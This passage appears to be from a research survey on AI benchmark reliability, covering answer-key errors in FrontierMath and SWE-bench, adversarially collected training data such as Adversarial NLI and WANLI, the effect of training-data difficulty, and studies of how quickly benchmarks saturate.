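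The estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models kept roughly the same ranking but scores rose across the board.

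OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro is one model with scores on both versions. The original scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the corrected ones from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. The last row applies the formula above to the corrected score, assuming that the model never gave the wrong answer listed in the key for a faulty problem (*b* = 0).

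| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original version | 50% | 38% |
| Share of original problems repaired or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Score on the corrected version | 82.5% | 58.5% |
| Original score predicted by the formula | 47% | 36% |

The predictions are within three points of the actual scores, so the faulty problems can explain almost all of the difference. The label ceiling on the original Tiers 1–3 was about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro was already close to it. Its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 52.4% in April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Anyone who trusted the answer key would have concluded that progress had slowed with almost half of the problems unsolved.

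The correction could also make progress look faster than it was. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, 35 points above the 52.4% that GPT-5.5 Pro had scored on the original version seven weeks earlier. But the change of version alone had raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score by 32 points. On Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, nearly 30 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, and the repairs cannot explain that gain because both models were tested on the corrected version.

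In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a model must fix a problem in a real software project, and the answer key is a set of tests that check whether its solution works. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote correct code but could not guess the tests' unstated requirements might therefore score no higher than about 84%.

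A plateau just below that level does not show that models have reached their limit or that they have mastered software engineering, because the tasks they still fail are too often faulty. OpenAI also found growing contamination, which made the models' successes doubtful too.

OpenAI recommended moving to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The company may have had a motive to find fault, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the benchmark in April, against 64.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But a separate audit, described in the forum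 post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

If the broken 30% of tasks had all been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. To reach 80.3%, the best model must have passed at least a third of them, even if it solved every sound task. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks have tests that check too little, which raises scores because an incomplete fix can pass. Other tests lower scores by rejecting working solutions that lack a detail the instructions leave out, such as the exact name of a piece of code. A model might still pass some of these by guessing the detail or remembering it from the published solution. OpenAI published no scores on the sound tasks alone, so the size of the real improvement behind the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is unknown.

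## Does harder training data make better models?

Harder training data improves models, but mostly on tests that resemble it. Training on Adversarial NLI raised RoBERTa's score on that benchmark by more than 20 points but left its MultiNLI score almost unchanged. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa, by contrast, raised the MultiNLI score by four points. On tests from other sources, harder data has sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes made models worse.

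### How workers built Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues collected the data in three rounds, each with these steps:

1. A writer on Mechanical Turk sees a short passage and one of the three labels, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The target model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
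3. When the model is wrong, the writer explains why it probably failed, and two other workers check the label. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie. The researchers discard pairs that remain in dispute.
4. The researchers train the next round's target on all the data so far, including the failed attempts, whose labels nobody checked.

The target in round 1 was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In round 2 it was RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus the round 1 data and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia, recast as inference). Round 3 used RoBERTa again and added the round 2 data. In rounds 2 and 3, writers faced one of several copies of the model, chosen at random for each attempt, so they could not rely on the quirks of a single copy. The passages came from Wikipedia, and round 3 added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to articles.

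| Round | Target | Training examples | Verified error rate | Mean attempts | Mean seconds per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 100,459 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa | 19,920 | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 |

The verified error rate, the share of all hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check, more than halved between rounds 1 and 2. But both the network and its training data had changed, and writers could make twice as many attempts. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare on Wikipedia passages because the network and the limit on attempts stayed the same. The extra training data lowered the error rate on those passages from 8.1% to 6.9%, and writers needed one more attempt on average.

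### Model or data?

Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with and without the new data, so we can compare the effects of the model and the data separately.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI (matched) | Adversarial NLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI only | 86.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI only | 90.8 | 31.1 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
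| BERT, with FEVER and adversarial data | 86.0 | 49.3 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa, with FEVER and adversarial data | 91.0 | 53.7 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

Switching from BERT to RoBERTa and training on the new data raises the MultiNLI score by 4.3 points. The better model accounts for nearly all of this, since the new data lowers BERT's score by 0.7 points and raises RoBERTa's by 0.2. On Adversarial NLI, changing both the model and the data adds 33.9 points. The new data alone adds 29.5 points for BERT and 22.6 for RoBERTa, so it accounts for between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the gain. FEVER contributes little of this, since adding it without the adversarial data raises RoBERTa's score by only 1.7 points.

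The effect of the model on Adversarial NLI is much less certain, because writers chose questions that BERT or RoBERTa would get wrong. BERT was the target in round 1, where it scores zero by construction, and RoBERTa was the target in rounds 2 and 3. Without the new data, RoBERTa's 11-point lead over BERT comes entirely from round 1, and it does worse than BERT on rounds 2 and 3. XLNet, which was never a target, scored 55.1% after training on all the data, ahead of RoBERTa, although it trailed RoBERTa by 1.4 points on MultiNLI.

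There is stronger evidence that the new data helped, because it raised scores even in rounds where the model being tested was not the target. BERT gained 19 points in round 2 and 15 in round 3, and RoBERTa gained 26 in round 1.

More examples alone do not explain the gain either. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MultiNLI with the adversarial data, keeping the total number of training examples fixed. RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on round 1, from 24.8% to 42.4% on round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% on round 3. Its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 90.8%.

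### What did the models learn?

Some of the gain may come from new annotation artifacts, which are clues to the label in the hypothesis itself. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from all the training data. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, only about two points below the version that was also given the passages. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored about 30%, slightly below chance. The adversarial training examples therefore contain clues that also work on the test set, and those clues could explain most of the improvement on these two rounds. The same explanation doesn't work for round 1, where including the passage added 24 points.

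Nie and colleagues interpret the result differently. They think the questions are so hard that the best models can't do better than guessing from the hypothesis. They also show that models learn real inference from the training data. RoBERTa scored 86.3% on MultiNLI after training only on Adversarial NLI, while a hypothesis-only version scored 51.9%. Both interpretations may be partly right. The test questions in rounds 2 and 3 are ones that RoBERTa got wrong when given the passage, so its ability to use passages would help less there than elsewhere.

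Models also learned the habits of particular writers. On test questions by writers whose work never appeared in the training set, the new data raised RoBERTa's score by 18.3 points, compared with 22.6 on the full test set. The difference is about a fifth of the full-set gain, though Nie and colleagues call it negligible.

Training on the adversarial data improved RoBERTa's accuracy on some stress tests that other researchers had built to probe specific weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms, but changed by half a point or less on negation, misleading word overlap and the hard part of SNLI.

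The large gain on numbers probably reflects what the writers chose to write about. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert label the kind of reasoning behind each of the 3,200 development questions. Numbers mattered in 41% of the questions in round 1, 39% in round 2 and 20% in round 3. They attribute the drop to writers exploiting BERT's weakness with numbers, which worked less often on later models that had trained on those examples. The new kinds of passage in round 3 may also have contained fewer dates and ages.

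### A randomised experiment on question answering

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a comparison group that Adversarial NLI lacks, workers who wrote about the same passages without a model to fool. The researchers randomly assigned workers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA (another pretrained network) or to write ordinary questions. All three groups wrote five questions about each Wikipedia passage for the same base pay, and workers in the adversarial groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

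The researchers built three training sets of 11,330 questions each from the passages where at least one question had fooled BERT. One set contained only questions that fooled BERT, another a random sample of the adversarial group's questions, and the third a random sample of ordinary questions. Each set had the same number of questions per passage. The researchers fine-tuned models on each set and tested them on three adversarial benchmarks from earlier work and 12 other datasets, almost all built without an adversary. The table shows average scores, counting only answers that exactly match the correct one.

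| Average exact match (%) | Adversarial tests, BERT | Adversarial tests, RoBERTa | Other 12 tests, BERT | Other 12 tests, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 17.7 | 24.3 | 33.2 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial questions, successful or not | 19.5 | 33.5 | 30.2 | 42.6 |
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 16.9 | 32.8 | 23.4 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's average score by about nine points on the adversarial tests but lowered it on the other 12 tests, which measure general reading comprehension. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa, with ordinary training questions for both, added 10.7 points on those 12 tests.

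RoBERTa did worst when trained on the questions that fooled BERT. On 11 of the 12 datasets, it scored lower than it did after training on ordinary questions. The exception was DROP, where it scored 34.1%, compared with 24.4% after training on ordinary questions. DROP's own writers also had to fool a model, and many of its questions involve arithmetic. As in Adversarial NLI, trying to fool the model led people to write about numbers. Numerical reasoning appeared in 18 of 100 sampled questions from the group that tried to fool BERT, compared with 7 of 100 ordinary ones. Far fewer of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", probably because BERT was good at dates. A training set that leaves out what a model already does well may misrepresent the task.

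Mixing old and new data removes most of the harm. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the random sample of adversarial questions raised this to 47.0%, and adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, so their target model never improved. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). To make this affordable, they used ten passages from old books and two labels, entailed or not entailed. Workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round under each of three conditions: with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, and with one retrained after every round. For the test set, researchers wrote about 1,000 hypotheses about the same passages, without a model to fool.

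For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the best model. That model's accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial data collected against the retrained target reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that ordinary data gave about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because adding ordinary data had stopped helping.

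This is better evidence for adversarial data than the original results on Adversarial NLI, because the test examples weren't written against a target model. The adversarial hypotheses were also more varied, and a hypothesis-only model predicted their labels correctly 70% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary data. They also helped ALBERT, a different network from the target. It scored 69.1% before training on any of the new data, 83.1% after training on the ordinary hypotheses and 85.8% after training on those written against the retrained target. Most of ALBERT's gain therefore came from having examples about these ten passages, and the adversarial method added 2.7 points.

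None of the three datasets helped with other passages. On HANS and MultiNLI, all the final models scored about the same as the model Wallace and colleagues started with. That may be because ten passages are too few to teach general skills. The experiment supports repeated rounds as a way to cover a narrow subject thoroughly, but it doesn't show that they improve inference in general.

### WANLI

The best evidence that new training data can improve inference more widely comes from *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built without a human adversary. The researchers trained a RoBERTa model on MultiNLI and looked for ambiguous examples, on which its predictions kept changing during training. They avoided examples that the model always got wrong, since these are often mislabelled. For each ambiguous example, they found four similar ones with the same label and had GPT-3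 write new pairs in the same pattern. One MultiNLI example equates a 5% chance that a part is free of defects with a 95% chance of a defect. Following this pattern, GPT-3 wrote a premise that 1% of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis that 99% were occupied.

A filter then kept the half of the new pairs that seemed most ambiguous. For each pair *x*, it computed

σ(x) = max over labels y of SDₑ[pₑ(y | x)],

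where pₑ(y | x) is the probability that the model gave label *y* after pass *e* through its training data, and SDₑ is the standard deviation across passes. A large value means that the model was undecided about at least one label. Two crowdworkers then labelled each pair and could revise or reject it. The result was 107,885 examples, of which workers had revised fewer than 4%.

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different datasets and tested it on inference questions from other sources. The tests included the diagnostic set that came with GLUE, HANS, and four inference tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

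| Training data for RoBERTa | Examples | HANS | GLUE diagnostics | BIG-Bench | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 64.7 | 32.4 |
| MultiNLI, partly replaced by Adversarial NLI | 393,000 | 79.9 | 67.8 | 72.3 | 54.6 |
| MultiNLI, partly replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 83.1 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 36.5 |
| Adversarial NLI | 163,000 | 80.6 | 65.7 | 77.1 | 55.2 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 41.1 |

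The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the data. Training on WANLI gives better results than training on MultiNLI on all four tests, with about a quarter as many examples. Adversarial NLI gives a large gain on its own test and on BIG-Bench, a small one on HANS and none on the GLUE diagnostics. Adding all of MultiNLI to WANLI lowers scores on HANS and BIG-Bench compared with WANLI alone, so including older, easier data can make a model worse.

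A better model can also raise scores on HANS without better data. BERT trained on MultiNLI averaged about 55% in McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's results. RoBERTa reached 78% with the same training data, and training on WANLI raised that to 89%. The two studies used different training settings and model sizes, but the better model seems to have contributed about twice as much as the better data.

WANLI's examples are harder, but they are also more varied and have fewer giveaway words, so difficulty may not be why the dataset was effective. Liu and colleagues could not afford to build the comparison datasets needed to show which steps mattered. A version made with the same procedure but from easy starting examples would have been especially useful.

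### Newer models on hard inference tests

By 2025, better models had improved performance on hard inference questions more than adversarial training data had. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI examples and compared them with older models trained on all 550,000. They tested both on six difficult datasets, including the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. They then replaced up to 500 training examples per label with harder ones, keeping the total at 10,000.

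| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | Adversarial NLI, round 3 | Average of six hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, all of SNLI | 92.6 | 28.3 | 42.6 |
| DeBERTa, all of SNLI | 93.1 | 37.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10,000 examples | 92.5 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples it was unsure about | 92.8 | 55.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10,000 examples | 92.6 | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with complex examples it wrote itself | 92.6 | 64.2 | 68.7 |

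Switching from RoBERTa to GPT-4o-mini raised the average score on the hard tests by 17 points. Training on harder examples added another 1.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini. All the models score about 93% on SNLI, so it shows almost none of the difference between them.

Gemini scored 64.1% on round 2 of Adversarial NLI and 61.5% on round 3 with no examples from the benchmark in its fine-tuning data. In 2019, RoBERTa had scored 48.9% and 44.4% with all the adversarial training data. A much better model could therefore score higher without that data. The data had seemed to explain most of the gain on this benchmark because the only models available at the time were two similar networks. Stacey and colleagues caution, however, that the language models may have seen some of the test sets in pretraining.

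Training on easy data can also make a model worse. Before fine-tuning, Gemini averaged 76.9% on the hard tests, 11 points higher than after training on SNLI. Training on the harder examples recovered only a quarter of that loss.

Choosing training examples that a model gets wrong did not help. Many of these examples had bad labels. When the researchers read 50 of them, they disagreed with the label on 54%, compared with 24% of the examples that GPT-4o-mini was unsure about and 4% of ordinary SNLI examples. Adversarial NLI avoids some of this problem in its test sets by having people verify each error, but an automatic search for hard training examples lacks that check.

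### How hard is too hard?

Reinforcement learning gives a clearer picture of why difficulty matters. In GRPO, a common method for training models to reason, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer gets a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model learns from

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because if its answers to a question are all right or all wrong, they all get the same reward.

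In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) selected a tenth of GSM8K's training problems by how often a model failed them. They trained each model on equal-sized subsets for the same number of steps.

| Gain on GSM8K (points) | Easiest 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
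| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Pikus and colleagues found that training on the hardest problems beat training on the easiest by up to 31 points, but beat training on a random sample by only one to five. The paper's title overstates the case, since a random sample already contains enough hard problems to provide most of the benefit. They report that only the hardest subset improved results on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics test, but the improvement was one more correct answer out of 15.

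Translation shows the same pattern. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that a model trained only on easy examples translated specified terms correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% after training on the same amount of only hard examples. Making a quarter of the examples hard gave 71% of that gain, and selecting hard examples beat random selection by just 1.3 points. The gain was largest for translation into Russian, a language absent from the terminology data, so the model had not simply memorised the terms.

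Problems can also be too hard for a model to learn from. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, used GRPO to train small Qwen models on mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. Leaving out the two hardest levels raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.6% to 38.4% overall, and from 12.5% to 14.9% on the hardest level. A random sample of all five levels, the same size as the easier set, did worse than the full set, so the benefit did not come from training on less data. The 3-billion-parameter model did equally well with or without the hardest problems. Yadav and colleagues think the small models almost never solved those problems and so got no useful signal from them, but expect much larger models to benefit.

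*Hard Examples Are All You Need* and *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* conflict less than their titles suggest, because how hard a problem is depends on the model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests this with problems that need a controlled number of operations. Its models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations in pretraining. Further training on problems of that length with reinforcement learning made the models more reliable, but did not increase the share of problems they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, did increase that share, both on problems of that length and on ones with 15 to 20 operations.

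Results from ordinary fine-tuning give less support for harder data as a general remedy. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. The models improved most on questions similar in difficulty to those they were trained on, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On some benchmarks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones than they were before fine-tuning. Each group had only about 76 to 1,200 questions, so larger training sets might transfer better.

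## How quickly do benchmarks saturate, and do new ones drive the measured gains?

Popular benchmarks often stop separating the best models within about two years. Scores on many others climb steadily or jump after a long lull, and about half of all benchmarks have too few results to show any pattern. New benchmarks make gains easier to see because they leave more room for scores to rise, but the historical record doesn't show that they make models improve faster.

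### What the famous cases leave out

The usual evidence that benchmarks are saturating faster is a comparison of a few well-known tests. Kiela and colleagues estimate that models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST (handwritten digits), about six to beat them on ImageNet (labelled photographs), and only about one to beat them on GLUE. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* gives "more than 15 years" for MNIST, and *Dynatask* (2022) gives about a year for SuperGLUE. However, it took nearly 20 months for a model to pass SuperGLUE's human baseline, compared with about 14 for GLUE. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* nevertheless describes SuperGLUE as saturating faster than GLUE.

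Kiela and colleagues drew the best-known chart of this trend. It places each test's first score at −1 and its human baseline at 0, so that

position = (score − human baseline) / (human baseline − first score).

If GLUE's first score is taken as the 70.0 of its best launch system, BERT's 80.5 closed 61% of the gap to human performance within about six months of GLUE's launch. That puts BERT at −0.39 on a scale where the first score is −1 and human performance is 0. But the whole gap was only 17 points, and when a benchmark's first model scores well, even small later gains produce a steep line. The release date also affects how quickly a benchmark appears to saturate. MNIST dates from 1998, long before large neural networks were practical, while GLUE came out just before the breakthrough that beat it.

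Famous tests are also an unusual sample, because a test becomes famous partly by attracting people who raise its scores. Reports can add to this bias. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a researcher says the team reviewed about 50 benchmarks for an annual report and left some out because their scores had barely moved. On ImageNet, the best accuracy rose only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, from 91%. Readers who see only the benchmarks in such reports will overestimate how often scores rise.

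### Three kinds of trajectory

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider sample of 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, drawn from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only 1,935 of these (51%) had results from three or more dates, so these data can't show whether the rest saturated quickly or slowly. Use was also very uneven. Among language datasets whose first results date from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

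To compare the shapes of progress, Ott and colleagues kept benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. The remaining 654 benchmarks had 1,079 trajectories, since some use several scoring measures. A clustering algorithm sorted the trajectories into three groups.

| Shape of the record scores | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
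| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Even among well-used benchmarks, the pattern that GLUE made famous accounts for only about a third of trajectories. Some of that third may not be saturation, since scores can level off because models have reached the ceiling, methods are stuck or researchers have moved on. The clustering can't distinguish these cases because it rescales each trajectory to run from its lowest score to its highest, so a plateau at 60% looks the same as one at 99%. Scores that were flat when the data ended may also have risen later.

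The repository is also incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited a sample of 20 datasets and found 14 with record results. From this they estimated that the repository held about a third of all record results, but because they found only 14 such papers, the true share could be from about a fifth to over half. Missing records can make steady growth look like a series of jumps.

### New benchmarks and record scores, 2015 to 2020

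If new benchmarks drive progress, large gains should follow a wave of new benchmarks, and this happened in language processing. Researchers created benchmarks much faster between 2015 and 2018, especially for question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation. Gains were modest until 2018, and large gains were slightly concentrated in 2018 and 2019. From 2019, researchers stopped setting new records on many benchmarks. In 2020 they launched fewer new benchmarks, mostly for inference and reasoning.

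Pretraining explains the same timing. BERT and its successors arrived in 2018 and 2019, and Ott and colleagues suggest that models' language abilities jumped while the benchmarks still had room for higher scores. Models also influence benchmarks. Ott and colleagues think that researchers turned to inference and reasoning in 2020 because models had become more capable, and the SuperGLUE team had chosen its tasks partly by testing BERT on them.

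The way Ott and colleagues measure gains limits what the timing can show. For each new record they calculate

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A),

where Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ the previous one, A the benchmark's first result and M its best. On a benchmark that climbs from 70 to 90, a step from 80 to 85 counts as 0.25. On one that climbs from 90 to 92, a half-point step counts just as much. The steps on every benchmark add up to 1, however far its scores rose. The measure can therefore date the gains on a benchmark, but it can't show whether models improved more in years with many new benchmarks.

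Counting records is no better, because spreading models over more benchmarks produces more records even when the models don't improve. Suppose that 100 equally good models have scores that differ only by luck. The second model to enter a benchmark has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. If all 100 enter the same benchmark, they would set about four records on average after the first result. If they are split evenly among ten benchmarks, they would set about 19 after the first result on each.

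Comparing similar tasks that received new benchmarks at different times would provide stronger evidence. If benchmarks speed up progress, models should start improving sooner on the task that got its benchmark first, as measured by a separate test that stayed the same throughout. Ott and colleagues' data don't include such a comparison.

### Does age predict saturation?

*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* compares the best models as of October 2019 with human performance on benchmarks from different years. The gap tends to be smaller for older benchmarks, which have had more time to attract good models, but the trend is not statistically significant.

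The exceptions help to explain why. Models had matched or passed people on SQuAD and bAbI, two large benchmarks from 2016, but were still well behind on the Story Cloze Test, which dates from the same year and asks for the right ending to a short story. One team had won a competition on it by exploiting the writers' habits of style. Researchers then seem to have lost interest, as the last leaderboard entry was more than a year old. Models also took years to master the Winograd Schema Challenge, the source of the pronoun puzzles in GLUE and SuperGLUE. It had very little training data, and experts had written it, which may have left fewer patterns to exploit. A benchmark can therefore last because it is hard, because it offers models little to learn from, or because nobody is trying to beat it.

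### Sixty benchmarks in 2026

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of saturation. It covers 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and Adversarial NLI. Most of the 60 come from model developers' reports and highly cited papers. By the study's index, 29 are highly saturated, including 14 that are very highly saturated.

The index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. It has three steps:

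1. Estimate the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]. The effective sample size, n_eff, is by default the square root of the number of questions.
2. Divide the difference by that uncertainty: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
3. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

A value near 1 means the top five models are too close to separate. Akhtar and colleagues classify values of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

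Suppose the top and fifth models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions. The default effective sample size is 100, so SE is 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, SE is 0.44 points, R is 4.5 and the index is about one in a billion. By ordinary statistics, a lead of 4.5 standard errors is almost certainly real, so the benchmark still separates the two models.

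The next table compares that invented case with MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Top and fifth scores | Questions | Lead in standard errors, full sample | Index, default | Index, full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% and 88% | 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.82 | almost 0 |
| MATH-500 | 99.2% and 98.2% | 500 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The lead on MATH-500 could easily be due to chance, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. The default index classifies both benchmarks as saturated, while the full-sample version classifies neither as saturated. Neither version's categories match the results of an ordinary significance test.

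Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would not dominate the results. They report that using the full sample keeps the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92) but leaves only 18% of them in the same category. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

A benchmark can have a high saturation index even if models haven't mastered its task. Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, but their index measures only the first condition. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model could end it.

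### What goes with a longer life?

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% are highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The average saturation index rises from 0.51 to 0.60 between the two groups. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, though age is one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that considers many properties together. All the scores come from a single snapshot, so the study compares benchmarks of different ages rather than following any of them over time. The 43% figure is better evidence of how quickly benchmarks saturate than the age trend is, since it suggests that the leading models' scores are close together on many widely used tests within two years.

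The other consistent predictor is size, with larger tests less saturated. Larger tests measure small differences more precisely, but the formula also gives them a lower index for the same scores. Scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.96 on 500 questions, 0.82 on 10,000 and 0.52 on 100,000. Some of the apparent benefit of size would therefore appear even if larger tests had no effect on how models perform.

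Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and advise against relying on secrecy to prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to tell whether secrecy helps a lot or not at all. Even if secrecy halved the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, an average of one of the four would be saturated instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

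Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups differ in other ways, and crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average. After adjustment for age, more heavily cited benchmarks were not significantly more saturated, contrary to what the Story Cloze Test would suggest.

### Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark can last longer if almost no model can answer its questions at first. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and considers a benchmark "already dead" if they start at 80%. It credits Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, with the more extreme idea of making questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better.

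Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions across many academic subjects, started within the recommended range. Phan and colleagues (January 2025) reported a best score of 8% in the paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, while the models of early 2025 had to answer without them, so the 66-point rise reflects both better models and access to tools. The starting score was also low by design, because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. As with Adversarial NLI, this lowers the scores of the models used for screening more than those of later models. But neither factor seems large enough to explain most of the rise from 8% to 74%.

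In Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot, the top five models on the exam were 11.4 points apart and the exam's index was only 0.22, so it still separated the leaders well even though scores were climbing fast. Its makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in a test by Artificial Analysis (October 2026), described in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. That score can't extend the original series, because the questions are different.

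*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a chart from the International AI Safety Report in which accuracy on an earlier science exam, made up of PhD-level questions, rises similarly, from 33% to 70% within 15 months. Very hard questions leave more room for improvement than GLUE did, but at this pace only enough for a couple of years.

### What a new test costs

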